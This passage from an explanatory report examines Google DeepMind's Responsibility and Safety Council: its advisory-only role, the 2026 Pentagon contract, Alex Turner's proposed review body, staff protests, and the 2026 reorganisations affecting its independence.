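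The old exclusions were narrower than they sounded. The weapons exclusion, for example, did not cover general-purpose software that an army might also use. The council can still recommend against a military project if its members think the risks outweigh the benefits. But reviewers can refuse a powerful colleague more easily by pointing to a rule than by winning an argument about risks and benefits, so the revision probably weakened their position in the cases where they would need it most.

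DeepMind's own exclusions might in theory still apply, because the company does not appear to have publicly withdrawn the Operating Principles, which TNW cited in 2023 as ruling out autonomous weapons. But Google DeepMind now mentions only the AI Principles when it describes how the council judges projects.

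## How much power and independence does the council have?

The Responsibility and Safety Council can advise, but no known public document gives it a veto. Google DeepMind's website describes it as "advising and partnering with research and product teams" on the company's most important work. Its strongest power on record was a possible role in approving plans for severe risks under the 2025 Frontier Safety Framework. The current version of the framework does not mention the council.

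### Can the council stop a release?

No known source shows the council stopping or delaying a model. This is only weak evidence that it never has, because companies rarely announce products they decide not to launch, and there would be little public record of changes the council requested early in a project.

The best-documented delay is that of Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro model, which had missed three release deadlines by August 2026, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), an article in Fortune. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the company had neglected the model's coding abilities. Her article does not mention a safety review as a cause, so the delay is not evidence that the council intervened.

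Another review team at Google, Responsible Innovation (RESIN), blocked the release of image generators and voice synthesis algorithms that could have been used to make deepfakes, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. Most teams did not have to ask for RESIN's advice, although every project had to go through a privacy review. Google DeepMind's council may have a similar gap, because the company doesn't explain who decides which work counts as its "highest impact work".

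In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, a few weeks after submitting its proposal. The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* reports that Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing", and that a spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on projects "where our models are most effective". It is unclear which body carried out the review. If it was the council, this would be the only known case in which its advice ended a project. The official explanation suggests that Google may not reveal when an ethics review has changed its plans.

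Google DeepMind has not published rules on who can overrule the council. Its Launch Review forum approves model releases, so it could presumably approve one against the council's advice. Google DeepMind's head and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, could presumably do the same. It is not known whether the council could take a disagreement to Alphabet's board.

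The council does not appear to publish its decisions. Technical reports sometimes mention that it reviewed a model, but they leave out what its members objected to and whether the developers followed their advice.

### Why keep the reviewers inside the company?

An internal council can see a project while there is still time to change it. Its members can read unpublished results, question the developers and ask for another test, whereas outsiders usually have to work with what the company gives them. Developers may also tell colleagues about a weakness they would hide from a competitor or a journalist. DeepMind began reviewing the risks of AlphaFold before the 2020 results were public, and outsiders could take part only because the company invited them.

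The main objection is that the council's members answer to the company they review. In 2023 Google DeepMind described them as its senior leaders. Google pays them, and some may be responsible for delivering the models under review. Even an honest reviewer might hesitate to delay a product that hundreds of colleagues had worked on for a year.

The independent panel that reviewed DeepMind Health avoided this problem, but its independence did not protect it from closure. So a review body also needs some protection against the company dissolving it, and the council has no publicly known protection of this kind.

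### Commercial limits on research papers

Google DeepMind also restricts research publications for commercial reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced stricter vetting of papers, including a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The company replied that its updated policies preserved its researchers' ability to publish.

The old committee reviewed papers, but there is no public evidence that the council wrote the rules for this vetting or applies them. Safety and commercial reviewers could well disagree about the same paper. For example, a study of a flaw in Gemini might help other developers fix the same flaw but embarrass Google in front of its customers. The council might recommend publishing the study, but it has no known power to require publication.

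### The Pentagon contract

The most public test of Google's internal oversight came in 2026, when the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, a rival developer, refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Nolan wrote that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. Google signed a deal with the Pentagon on 27 April. A spokesperson said the company had amended its contract, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

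The full contract is not public. According to press reports, it says the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions and requires Google to help adjust its safety settings when the government asks. OpenAI, which signed a similar deal, said it kept "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

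These terms could undo the council's work. For example, its members might recommend releasing a model only with certain filters, and Google would then have to help the Pentagon change those filters.

Alex Turner, a research scientist who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, raised a second problem in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). The company's test is whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks, and Turner asked how Google could apply it without knowing what the military would do with Gemini. Google can scan ordinary customers' requests for signs of misuse, even though it doesn't know all their plans. But Turner expects the military to run Gemini on isolated networks that send nothing back to Google, though he is guessing about the exact setup.

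### Turner's attempt to stop the deal

Turner spent about two months trying to prevent the contract. He organised a petition to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, which about 250 colleagues signed. He also took holiday to write a 25-page proposal for limits on military AI and a group of senior staff to oversee them.

The limits would have required human control over each use of force and barred the use of AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people not already under investigation. They would still have allowed missile defence and logistics.

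Turner's proposed Review Body is a useful comparison with the council, because he designed it to be acceptable to Google:

- **Members.** The chief scientist would appoint seven senior employees. Google's cloud division, which sells to the government, would have two of the seats, and members could not review their own deals.
- **Power.** The body would advise in private and could delay a contract by at most 10 days.
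- **Being overruled.** Managers could ignore its advice, but a yearly report to all AI employees would reveal that they had.
- **Closure.** Google could dissolve the body only after giving notice and disclosing any breaches that remained unresolved.

Like the council, this body would have been internal and advisory. The main difference is that employees would have learned when managers overruled it. Turner also gave the chief scientist control over appointments, so a chief scientist who favored military contracts could have filled the body with people who agreed.

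According to Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Dean did not take up a suggestion that he lead the body. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to more junior colleagues, who liked the idea but warned that an answer would take months. The senior staff never gave him their assessment. Their side is not public, and Turner accepted that there might have been a legitimate reason. He learned of the Pentagon deal from a group chat at 11:45 p.m. and left the company on 9 June.

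Turner approached the chief scientist, the chief executive, the legal department and policy staff, but his long essay never mentions the Responsibility and Safety Council. This suggests that he did not see the council as a place to challenge a contract, although he may have left it out, since he kept some of his conversations private. The council may also have had no say, because Google amended a company-wide contract and the council belongs to Google DeepMind.

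Turner concluded that Google DeepMind's experiment in governance had failed, and called for binding contracts, independent auditors and review bodies that a company cannot quietly dissolve. His evidence for weak oversight is good, but he goes too far when he infers from the final terms that Dean probably never threatened to resign. Turner conceded that the Pentagon would have refused his proposal, so senior staff might have pushed hard in private and still lost.

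### Other employees and management's answer

Andreas Kirsch, another Google DeepMind research scientist, called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words", Nolan reported. He also wrote an essay, *Trust is not Governance*. According to Turner, Kirsch independently reached the same conclusion about how little Hassabis's seat at the table had achieved.

Management was already defending its approach before the deal. At a staff meeting in January, Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's vice president for global affairs, said the company had a "robust process" for checking defence partnerships against the AI Principles. Hassabis said he was "very comfortable" with the approach, according to Claw Times, a minor news site that cited a March report based on a recording. The council judges projects against the same principles, but neither man is quoted as saying who carries out the process. Sofia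 Liguori, a research engineer in Britain, complained to Bloomberg that managers encouraged staff to trust the leadership but left everything "very broad", according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

Hassabis once sought a legal structure that would keep DeepMind's technology safe no matter who ran Google, but he later decided that he could achieve more by earning the trust of Google's leaders and taking part in their decisions. In *The Infinity Machine*, a biography that Turner quotes, he said that a board set up to govern the technology would probably fail "when it came to the crunch", and that rules written years in advance would probably set the wrong limits.

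Hassabis is right that a board can fail under pressure, but as Turner replied, an executive faces the same pressure. An executive also has shares, friendships and a reputation tied to the company. He loses his influence when he changes jobs, and Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of the laboratory about three months after Google signed the contract.

Some employees want more formal protection. London staff began a campaign for union recognition in May 2026, partly because of the Pentagon deal, and have called for independent ethics oversight. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that by December about 1,200 London employees were preparing to vote. The organisers want a right to refuse work on ethical grounds, especially work on technology that helps armies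 automate killing. One engineer's refusal would rarely stop a project, since a manager could assign someone else, but a whole team's refusal might. Neither Nolan nor Steinhorn mentions the council in connection with the campaign.

Liguori resigned in October over the company's military contracts, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). *‘Nice face of the devil’* (Breese, 2026) reports that her resignation led Google to reverse its position on silencing former staff. If former employees can now speak more freely, one may eventually describe how the council works.

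### The reorganisations of 2024 and 2026

In April 2024, Google moved Google Research's Responsible AI teams to Google DeepMind to bring them closer to model development, Pichai wrote in *Building for our AI future*. Other responsibility teams had recently joined Google's central Trust and Safety team.

In August 2026 Google announced internally that Google DeepMind's AI responsibility team would move to the global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. The team of about 90 people was due to move in early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). It is not known how many of its members, if any, came from Google Research in 2024.

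The Wall Street Journal's Erin Woo first reported the move after seeing an internal email, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). The team tested models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studied how chatbots affect the people who use them. Some members worried that they would lose independence and access to the Gemini developers' work, which would make it harder to know what to test. Several asked to join research teams staying in Google DeepMind, but the company refused, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

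Both arguments are plausible. A larger central group could share expertise and might find it easier to criticise Gemini's developers, because the two would no longer share a boss. But in 2024 Google itself had argued for putting responsibility staff near the people who build the models. A division that represents Google to governments also has an interest in how test results look to them.

Google had made a similar change in 2022, when it moved RESIN into the compliance unit of its global affairs division to provide "more centralized governance across all Google product areas". Some of RESIN's members also feared that the move would skew their work.

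Moving the AI responsibility team did not abolish the council, which is a separate body. The team tests and studies models, and the council reviews evidence and makes recommendations. The council can judge a model only on the evidence it receives, and it may receive less if the testers lose access to the developers. Helen King leads the team and co-chairs the council, so if she moved with her staff, one of the council's leaders now works outside Google DeepMind.

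### New leadership

Google DeepMind's management also changed in August 2026. Hassabis became the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the executives who wrote the 2022 account of the old committee, took over the unit as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. According to memos by Pichai and Hassabis in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, he oversees Gemini's development, advanced research and the Gemini app. The memos do not mention the council.

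Three engineers told Nolan that the change shifted power from London to Google's Californian headquarters, and that the laboratory was losing some independence without its own chief executive. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said Google DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

Axios reported that Kavukcuoglu told staff the mission to build AI responsibly "does not change", but that his main focus was delivering the company's plans for Gemini. At the time, Google was behind its competitors and had lost several top researchers, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). That probably made it harder for reviewers to recommend a delay. However, Kavukcuoglu knows the review process well, and there is no evidence that he has weakened it.

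### The council in late 2026

Google DeepMind's website still described the council on 24 November 2026, more than two months after the responsibility team was due to move. It named the co-chairs as Lila Ibrahim, listed as chief operating officer, and King. The company does not appear to have announced that it has replaced either of them or ended the council. The council therefore probably still exists, but the page may be out of date, since it does not mention the 2026 reorganisation.

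With access to the council's records, independent auditors of the kind Turner called for could check which projects it reviewed, how often managers rejected its advice and whether developers met its conditions before launch. An audit limited to written policies would reveal little about how the council handles disagreements. The public would benefit only if the auditors could publish their findings.
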